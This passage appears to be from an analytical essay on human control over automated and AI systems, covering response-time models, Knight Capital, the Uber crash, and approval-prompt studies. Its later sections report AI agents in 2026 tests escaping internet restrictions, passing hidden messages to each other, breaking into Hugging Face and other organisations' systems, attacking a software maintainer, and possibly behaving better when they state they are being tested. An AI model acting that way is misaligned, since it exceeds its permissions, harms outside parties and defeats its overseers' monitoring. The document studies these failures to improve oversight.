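In their example, agents plan delivery routes, check them and send out vehicles. At first every trip needs a fresh route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Then the agents learn to keep old routes and repair broken connections. Deliveries get faster and no agent breaks a rule, but when the supervisor next closes a region, vehicles keep entering it. Han and Boyle call the old restriction "operable but ineffective". The supervisor would have kept control by first adding a gate that lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorisation for its region.

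They require that at every stage of the system's growth there be at least one available intervention *J* for which

Risk(*J*) ≤ ε and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*

where ε is the highest acceptable chance of the forbidden effect and *u* is the least useful service that must continue. Shutting everything down satisfies any limit on risk, but it fails as soon as *u* is above zero.

This kind of reversibility concerns what the system can do next. Han and Boyle accept that physical consequences may persist, since closing the region doesn't bring back a vehicle that has already entered it. Their proposal therefore preserves the ability to intervene in time but doesn't replace timely intervention. They also suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restart it, because stopping usually requires less evidence than restarting. In the benefits office, any caseworker who saw a suspicious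 pattern could halt new suspensions at once, but resuming them would require new evidence and someone else's approval.

### Detection, reaction and escalation

An intervention can work perfectly and still come too late. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, state the condition for being in time. (Both work in the US Federal Reserve System and write in their own names.) They consider a fault that builds up gradually, such as a trading agent whose position creeps towards a limit. Monitoring can contain it only if

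*E*[*D*] + *τ* < *T*

where *E*[*D*] is the average time it takes to detect the fault, *τ* is the time it takes to react, and *T* is the time the fault takes to reach the limit.

Suppose detection takes 20 minutes, reaction takes 15, and the fault reaches the limit after 30. The response then comes five minutes late. Saving more than five minutes on either step would be enough on average, but some faults take longer than average to detect, so a sensible operator would want a larger margin. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a response that takes exactly as long as the fault takes to reach the limit fails at least half the time.

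Now suppose the action can't take effect for 24 hours. The same 35 minutes then leave 23 hours and 25 minutes to spare. The hold helps only if someone looks during it, so it protects nobody if the office learns of errors only from successful appeals. If a caseworker checks the pending suspensions once a day and needs an hour to cancel one, she will be too late for any that the system issued in the hour after her previous check. That is about one in 24 if suspensions are spread evenly over the day.

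How often someone looks also matters more than one might expect, because a single reading seldom gives enough evidence to act on. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the detection time as

*E*[*D*] = Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / *I*)

where Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerance for false alarms, and *I* measures how much each check reveals. In their example, a monitor checks a trading agent every tenth of a second, with α = 0.001 and *I* = 0.2. It needs about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds, and the position takes 20 seconds to reach its limit. If the monitor checked every 30 seconds instead, those 35 checks would take more than 17 minutes. Adding monitors may not help either, since monitors that all read the same log share its errors.

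### Effects that leave no time to react

Nagaraj and Lee treat irreversible effects separately, such as a wire transfer that goes out or an order that executes. In their model these happen in an instant and at random, at an average rate Λ. The chance of at least one during a period of length *t* is

1 − *e*^(−Λ*t*)

If such an event happens on average once in 1,000 days, the chance of one within a year is about 31%. The formula has no term for monitoring, so adding monitors or making them faster can't lower that chance. The operator learns of the event only when it happens, and by then it is complete. The chance falls only if Λ is reduced beforehand, for example by removing the agent's ability to make the transfer. If that made the event ten times rarer, the chance would fall to under 4%.

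Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this result depends heavily on assuming that the irreversible step takes no time and that nothing anyone does while the system is running affects how often such steps occur. In practice there may be warning signs. The agent at Meta deleted more than 200 emails while its user was trying to stop it, so a working stop command could have saved many of them, though not the first. Someone who sees an agent behaving oddly may also prevent an irreversible step by cutting off its access. The result is therefore about harm that comes without warning, and it does not show that monitoring never prevents irreversible harm.

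Nagaraj and Lee also explain that a settlement delay or a confirmation step opens a gap between starting an action and completing it, and that people can intervene if the gap is longer than their detection and reaction times combined. They count such delays as prevention because someone has to build them in beforehand. The 24-hour hold is prevention in this sense, and it gives the caseworker a pending action to cancel.

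Trading firms are cited as an example of good practice because they block oversized orders before the orders reach the market, instead of relying on a monitor to catch them afterwards. One well-known firm had left out that block.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, flooded the market with unintended orders. The software followed fixed rules and wasn't AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. The firm settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

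A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete. While handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent out millions of its own. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had also sold $3.15 billion of other shares by mistake.

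Knight's main problem was responding to the error rather than detecting it. Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the router. Staff didn't usually read these messages, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool displayed completed trades and could not block new orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one repair attempt, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too.

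The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion. At a steady rate, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in under a second. A person watching the screen could have reduced the loss by disconnecting the router early, but only an automatic block could have enforced the limit.

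Most of the trades that Knight's router made by accident stood. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Even in those six, it cancelled only trades beyond a set price, as Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) reports. For Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before, the cut-off was $4.68. Under the exchanges' rules, which the Federal Register (2010) describes, cancellation depended on how far a trade's price had moved from a reference price, usually that of the last sale, so an accidental trade at an ordinary price was valid.

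Knight wanted to cancel more of its trades and the SEC refused to bend the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012). The SEC had a good reason to refuse, because every accidental trade had someone on the other side. It found that the price movements had left some traders worse off and others better off. If a person had sold shares to Knight and spent the proceeds on other shares, canceling the trade would have undone a sale that person had already relied on, much as restoring an old version of a file erases a colleague's later edit.

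So Knight had to sell what it had bought. Knight first put the cost at $440 million, as Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Knight later put the cost at $461.1 million and took a further charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position. The sales got rid of the unwanted shares, but they were new trades at new prices and did not undo the old ones.

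Regulators already had many of the relevant rules. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule, binding from July 2011, that required brokers to have controls designed to stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under that rule and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). Two months before Knight's failure, the SEC had also approved a mechanism to prevent trades outside a set price band, as Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* shows, although the mechanism is sometimes taken for a response to that failure.

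The Knight failure sped up the SEC's work on a proposal to make exchanges protect the capacity and integrity of their systems, according to *How the Knight Algo-Glitch Might Impact You* (2012). The SEC's chair said the agency had no concrete plans to change the rules on cancelling trades, Financial Planning reported in *Schapiro: No "Concrete Plan" to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules*.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

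### Control over an outcome and over the decision

When the exchange cancelled trades in the six stocks, it controlled whether those trades would stand, but it had not controlled Knight's router. It hadn't written the code and had no part in the router's decisions to send the orders. The tribunal that restores a claimant's payments is in much the same position. A body can have the power to reverse a decision's effects without having had power over the decision itself, so a successful reversal is not evidence that anyone controlled the decision.

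Reversal can still give someone control over a later outcome. Suppose the benefits office checked every suspension afterwards and reliably repaid each wrongly suspended claimant by day 10, whether or not she appealed. If her landlord would act only on day 40, the office would control whether its mistake made her lose the flat. It still wouldn't control whether she went without money for the first nine days, or whether the system suspended her at all.

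The office has this control only if the repair comes before the intervention deadline for that outcome and the office can reliably find and correct the error. The actual appeals process meets neither condition, because it pays only on day 60 and does nothing for people who never appeal. If a claimant keeps her home anyway because she has savings, that doesn't count as control by the office.

For some actions, people need control only over the outcome. A writer might let an agent edit her draft because she has a complete backup and nobody else will see the file before she checks it. If she dislikes an edit, she can restore the old text and lose only a few minutes. She has some control over the agent's decisions because she chose the task and set the limits. The backup doesn't add to that control, but it lets her decide how long a bad edit lasts. If the agent instead emails the draft to her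 publisher, she can still restore the file, but she has no control over what the publisher has read.

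## Whether people meet the conditions for control in practice

If an agent is about to email a writer's unfinished draft to a publisher, the writer has to stop it before the email goes out. On the strict view, she controls the email only if she has the knowledge, authority, means and time to stop it, all at once. If people almost never have all four, the strict view may describe an ideal nobody can meet.

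Even if each of the four conditions is usually met, all four together may not be. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The least common condition also caps how often all four can hold. If three conditions each held 95% of the time and the fourth only 20%, all four would hold in about 17% of cases, and that would rise only to 20% if the first three always held.

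Earlier research gives some reason for pessimism. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), Green (2022) argued that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms generally fail to address the algorithms' basic flaws and make the algorithms look legitimate. Vaccaro and co-authors' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

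These findings concern accuracy rather than control. A doctor who overrides correct advice makes the team less accurate but still changes the decision. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, accepts that studies consistently find no improvement from human oversight, but objects that many of them use highly stylised experiments and treat very different kinds of oversight as the same.

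### Knowledge: whether reviewers notice the error

Reviewers can correct only the errors they notice, and advice from a machine can make errors harder to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion, even when it conflicts with one's own training or other evidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

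Explanations don't necessarily help. TechDispatch describes another experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation. The explanation may have made the bad advice more convincing.

The largest recent test involved Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while an automated classifier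 blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. Someone whose own database was at risk might look more carefully. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, though, since they were the same throughout. More importantly, the comparison leaves out harmless commands, so a useless classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

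It is debatable whether the other 910 testers lacked control. If control requires only that a person be in a position to know, they had it and failed to use it, like the caseworker who lets a wrongful suspension through, since they could see the command and could have refused it. But for Chin and colleagues control has to be reliable, and only about one tester in seven stopped the dangerous command. By that standard, a company that relied on such approvals would lack control over dangerous commands.

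People can do much better than this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in the documents for debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor. The reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88%, and they spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the debt's balance at the time the lender wrote it off.

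The two tasks differ in many ways, but one difference seems important. Checking was the main job of the people reviewing debt cases, while the coders were trying to do something else and the requests kept interrupting them.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the benefits office sent its caseworkers only the suspensions that the system marked as uncertain, even attentive caseworkers would miss the system's high-confidence errors.

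### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve requests without checking them. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous. One reads carefully and refuses exactly those 30. The other refuses 30 at random, catching about one dangerous request on average. Both have approved 97%. To tell them apart, we need to know what share of the dangerous requests each one refused, and what share of the harmless ones.

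The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that people do pay attention when the question is worth their time. But someone may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger either.

Data from real sessions is more relevant. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier checked actions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

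Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from new users. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The news site The Decoder puts it less favourably, writing that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

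Users interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with preventing harm, and the figures don't include harmful actions that nobody interrupted, so they don't settle whether people meet the conditions for control.

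### Authority: whether reviewers may disagree

TechDispatch draws its evidence about authority from cases rather than experiments. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the algorithm, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override it. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

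Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because management set targets for the number of notices and cared less about their accuracy.

These cases are discouraging evidence about how organisations behave, but they don't show that the strict view's requirements are impossible to meet. A manager who has banned overrides can lift the ban, and a department can stop rewarding volume, without better technology or unusually vigilant staff.

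### Means: what a person can change

Even a reviewer with full authority can change only what the system lets them change. Chiodo and colleagues formalize this using an oracle machine, a model from the theory of computation in which a computer can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if the answer can lead the machine to different final outputs, and an emergency stop doesn't count as an output.

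| Arrangement | Real questions to the person | What the person can change | Example: a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Whether the process finishes | Take the one suggested route or ignore it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The final choice | Pick the fastest route or the most fuel-efficient |
| Involved interaction | More than one, often with no limit set in advance | The direction of the work and its result | Say who you are visiting and when, and perhaps learn that the train is better |

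In trivial monitoring, the machine computes the same function whoever is watching, and the person can only stop it from delivering the result. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction in computer science, in which the machine makes one query and outputs the answer. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can make repeated queries and use each answer in its next step.

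More involvement gives a person more chances to notice a problem and use their own judgment, but it also makes the process harder to predict and explain. Involvement can also be for show, because a system may ask many questions and then ignore the answers.

The mathematics leaves out how much a person can handle. In theory, a machine that asks 20 yes-or-no questions could instead present every combination of answers as one final choice, but nobody could choose sensibly among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options.

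"Trivial" is also a misleading word for cases where doing nothing is an acceptable outcome, because the power to stop the process is then enough. A caseworker who can only cancel a pending suspension is a trivial monitor in this sense, yet cancelling it gives the claimant everything she needs. That power is not enough if the system wrongly proposes to pay a new claimant half of what he is due, because stopping the process leaves him with nothing.

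A reviewer's decision to stop an action also has to take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the agent able to proceed, from an effective gate, which connects the reviewer's decision to whatever carries out the action. An organisation can test which it has by rejecting a harmless action and checking whether it happens anyway.

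### Time: supervising a car

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues report that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly misclassified what it had detected. It first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before the impact and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, roughly a human reaction time. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

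The driver wouldn't have needed the warning if she had been watching the road, but she had been looking down for about six seconds. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without requiring her to do anything. Whether a supervisor has enough time to respond depends partly on how ready she is, and long periods of uneventful automation make people less ready.

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance, leaving out four interviews conducted in German. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues first reported the interviews in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at any time. In the interviews, 39 drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned keeping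 one hand on it. One driver rested his hands under the wheel on the highway and jiggled it whenever the car prompted him.

In 28 interviews, drivers said their readiness to take over depended on which system they were using. They were generally more relaxed with Autopilot and more alert with Full Self-Driving Beta, which also worked on city streets and which they trusted less. Another 19 drivers mentioned accepting responsibility for the car, including one who expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. These numbers count only people who raised each subject, and most were recruited through Tesla forums, so they aren't estimates for drivers in general. Still, the interviews suggest that people can sincerely accept responsibility for a car while being less prepared to control it.

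*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) proposes that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, people will tend to supervise a system less well as it becomes more reliable, because they will perceive less hazard and feel less responsible.

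In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared how drivers behaved with how much control they felt they had. They put 24 drivers in a simulator, where the car steered itself at a fixed speed. In each of eight automated drives, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit him if the driver hadn't intervened. In half of the drives, the driver and the automation both acted on the wheel continuously ("shared control"). In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over ("traded control").

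Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster under shared control. Part of that gap may exist only because the researchers defined the start of a reaction differently in the two modes. But the car also stayed further from a collision under shared control, which suggests the benefit was real.

The researchers had expected drivers who reacted quickly to report feeling more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). Drivers under shared control both felt more in control and reacted faster, which counts against complacency as the explanation. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. They call their evidence preliminary, and the drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. Still, an organisation that asks its supervisors whether they feel in control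 should also measure their reaction times.

Sometimes the human check uses up the time available to respond. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in 2019, the alarm system detected it, but French alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. A guard had to climb to the attic to check. He went to the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

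### Better conditions or other safeguards

These results could be a reason to improve the conditions under which people intervene. The office can hold a decision for longer, show reviewers better evidence, or narrow what a system may do so that fewer decisions need review. The study of debt cases and the simulator both support this, because people did better when conditions improved. Narrower permissions take work to maintain, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

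A delay helps only if people lack time. Anthropic's testers could have taken longer over the dangerous command, but most approved it anyway. Another hour would probably have changed little, whereas the Uber driver could have used a few more seconds of warning.

Others would conclude that we should stop relying on people at the moment of action and use other safeguards. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it made the classifier the default for many Claude Code users. In its study, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier had let through. Using both would therefore have caught 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

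The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the classifier still missed 11%. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, improvements to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

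Both responses fit the strict view if it allows for control in advance, because the classifier acts before the command runs, but nothing in these studies supports counting appeals or compensation as control. The studies give good reason to doubt that a tired person at an approval prompt is in control, though someone else may still be able to prevent the harm in time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems. Of these, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

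### Measurements that would decide between them

The most useful experiment would plant known errors and change one condition at a time. The benefits office could mix wrongful suspensions it has already identified into its caseworkers' files, without changing anyone's payments. Some caseworkers would work as usual, others would get fewer files, and others would get the same number with the key evidence highlighted. The office would count how many wrongful and how many correct suspensions each group cancelled.

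If caseworkers with fewer files or better evidence caught most of the errors without cancelling many correct suspensions, the office should improve caseworkers' conditions. If they still missed most errors when they had good evidence, plenty of time and clear permission to disagree, the office should rely on something other than their review.

The office would need to plant enough errors to measure the detection rate reliably. In Jarmak's example about checking automated graders, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A typical random sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, one miss changes it by 2.5 points.

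*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists measures besides error detection, including whether people override the wrong outputs and how the arrangement performs in the long run. For control, the office should record how many cancellations took effect before the 24 hours were up. It should also compare how much human work different systems need, since small differences between systems can change that amount. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

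Without such measurements, planners have to guess how good their reviewers are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag errors in American food assistance payments, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. If they corrected only 60%, AI-guided review alone would bring 17 jurisdictions to the target, and if they corrected all of them, it would bring 21. Varying the AI's detection rate between 60% and 100% also gives 17 and 21, so in this simulation the reviewers' performance matters as much as the AI's.

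Finally, the office should weigh errors by the harm they do. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, but if one of those six would have wiped a hospital's records, the human check might have been worth keeping for that kind of command alone.

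## Whether institutions learn soon enough to control later decisions

Reviewers who miss an error can still leave evidence that prevents the next one. That supports the institutional view of control only if the organisation acts on the evidence before it makes later decisions. The benefits office changed its rule in time for the claimants in month four. To judge whether an organisation learned in time in a real case, it helps to establish when the failure happened, when someone first saw a sign of it, when the organisation understood it, when someone stopped it, when the people harmed got redress, and when the organisation made a lasting change.

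### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around restrictions on their internet access and on communication with one another. While looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

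| Date | What happened | What OpenAI could still control |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service | Almost everything that followed |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices both the messages and the forbidden access | What the models went on to learn in training |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Whether agents broke into Hugging Face, two weeks later |
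| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI takes the service offline | Whether and how to restart |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and within a day agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again | Whether agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | How far they got |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the break-in | Further damage, including to its own systems |
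| 18–26 August | OpenAI announces wider monitoring and new rules for responding to alerts | Later training and tests |

OpenAI stopped the tests 54 days after the internal team's first sighting. This was too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which began on about day 46. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity using its own AI-assisted defences, according to Buie-Moltz (2026) in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

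Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only in a July audit. That is true of the organisation as a whole, but some people understood much sooner. By 27 June responders had worked out that agents in a test were leaving each other messages and using an internal service to move through the network. They could have recommended stopping the test but advised that this wasn't necessary. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July had authority that the responders lacked, but did not know how significant the messages were.

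OpenAI learned enough on 5 July to close the weakness it had found. It told the software's maker the next day and restarted the tests the day after that, but the agents then found another way out. The repair hadn't addressed why agents were looking for ways out, which was that some of their tasks seemed impossible. On 8 May an agent had tried to get past the restrictions because its task depended on web documents it couldn't reach. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

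OpenAI's delay in learning from its agents' behaviour also changed the models. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that training had rewarded some of the related cheating. The agents that rebuilt the message system in July had trained during the weeks when the first one existed.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It already had similar monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. More alerts might not have been enough, since staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The more important change may be the rule OpenAI adopted in August, which made pausing the default response to the most severe alerts. Responders are now expected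 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's public summary says that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while the technical report of the same day says they "could" have. An outside judgment would be useful, but OpenAI asked the two research groups that reviewed the incident, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period leaves out the sighting in late May and the decision on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

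### The next escape

The new rule was soon tested when, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Monitoring caught it, but the run didn't stop automatically as it was expected to, which led to confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

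That is five times the 30 minutes in the August rule. In the summer, 22 days passed between the first alert and the final decision to stop the tests, about 200 times as long. OpenAI's response in September was also broader. It paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its defences again, whereas in July it had resumed testing two days after taking the service offline. The September pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

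OpenAI had become much better at responding to an escape, but the agent still got out, even though its training already penalised the behaviour. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

The November document also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they are only the last part of the delay:

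time to stop = time to raise the alert + time to decide + time to carry out the order

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity, and gives staff another 30 minutes to decide whether to stop the job. If both steps take the full time, the job stops after an hour and 35 seconds, and an instant switch would save only the 35 seconds. The new switch is still valuable because it gives staff a reliable way to end a run that should have ended by itself. But if most of the delay in September was spent working out whether the run was supposed to stop, a faster switch would have done little to shorten it.

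According to Fortune (2026), the August arrangement triggers an automatic pause when nobody resolves an alert in time. But in its own text, OpenAI left the pause to people and described fully automatic shutdown as a goal. The difference matters when judging what OpenAI controlled in September, because an organisation that wrongly believes a stop is automatic may have nobody ready to do it by hand.

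### Learning from another company's mistake

Anthropic knew of no incidents of its own when OpenAI disclosed one on 21 July. The disclosure led it to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed all four between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it attributed the internet access to a misconfigured test environment and judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

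The transcripts of those runs contained the first signal, but Anthropic recognised it only when another company's trouble gave it a reason to look. By then the runs were over, so the search couldn't control any of them, but it let Anthropic identify the affected organisations and fix the environment for later tests. By early September Anthropic had also built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune. Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after the other company's, which is fast. However, we still don't know from this how long the failures had gone unnoticed, and the fourth case shows that the first count was incomplete.

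In a separate incident in July, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its maintainer during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it describes replaying the scenario with different models and instructions. Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays.

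The lower attack rate in newer models may reflect institutional learning, but their output also included more frequent statements that they were being tested. Suppose an older model attacks in 40 of 100 runs and a newer one in 10. If the newer model's output includes such a statement in 75 runs, and it never attacks in those, all 10 attacks occur in the other 25. Its attack rate in those 25 runs is 40%, the same as the older model's overall rate, so the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

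The institute's other results make even this explanation uncertain. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate, so a model's statements about its surroundings may have little to do with its behavior. General improvements in training could also explain the difference. Lessons from July can't have contributed much to a newer model that had finished most of its training before then. If developers trained a model on scenarios very like this one, it might do better on the replay without behaving better elsewhere. To show learning, someone would have to compare versions of a model before and after a specific change, using scenarios the developers hadn't seen.

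*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught, and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed those problems. But it published the account on 20 July, the same day it discovered that other agents of its own were probably behind the break-in at Hugging Face. One part of the company had therefore gone through nearly the whole process of learning from failures before another had completed the first steps.

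### Robodebt

Technology companies at least have a strong interest in noticing when their agents attack other firms. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the government was collecting money from the people its errors harmed.

The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so the department calculates that it has overpaid her and sends her a debt notice. The calculation did not require AI, and anyone with her payslips could have seen the mistake.

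The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its findings and the related court cases give these dates:

| Date | What happened | What the government could still control |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Departmental lawyers warn that averaging doesn't fit the law | The whole scheme |
| July 2015 | The scheme begins, with automation on a large scale from 2016 | Every later debt |
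| March 2017 | A tribunal member finds that averaging can't establish a debt, and the government neither appeals nor changes the scheme | The debts of the next 32 months |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that debts based only on averaging are unlawful | Later debts, and repayment of earlier ones |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts on averaging alone | Repayment |
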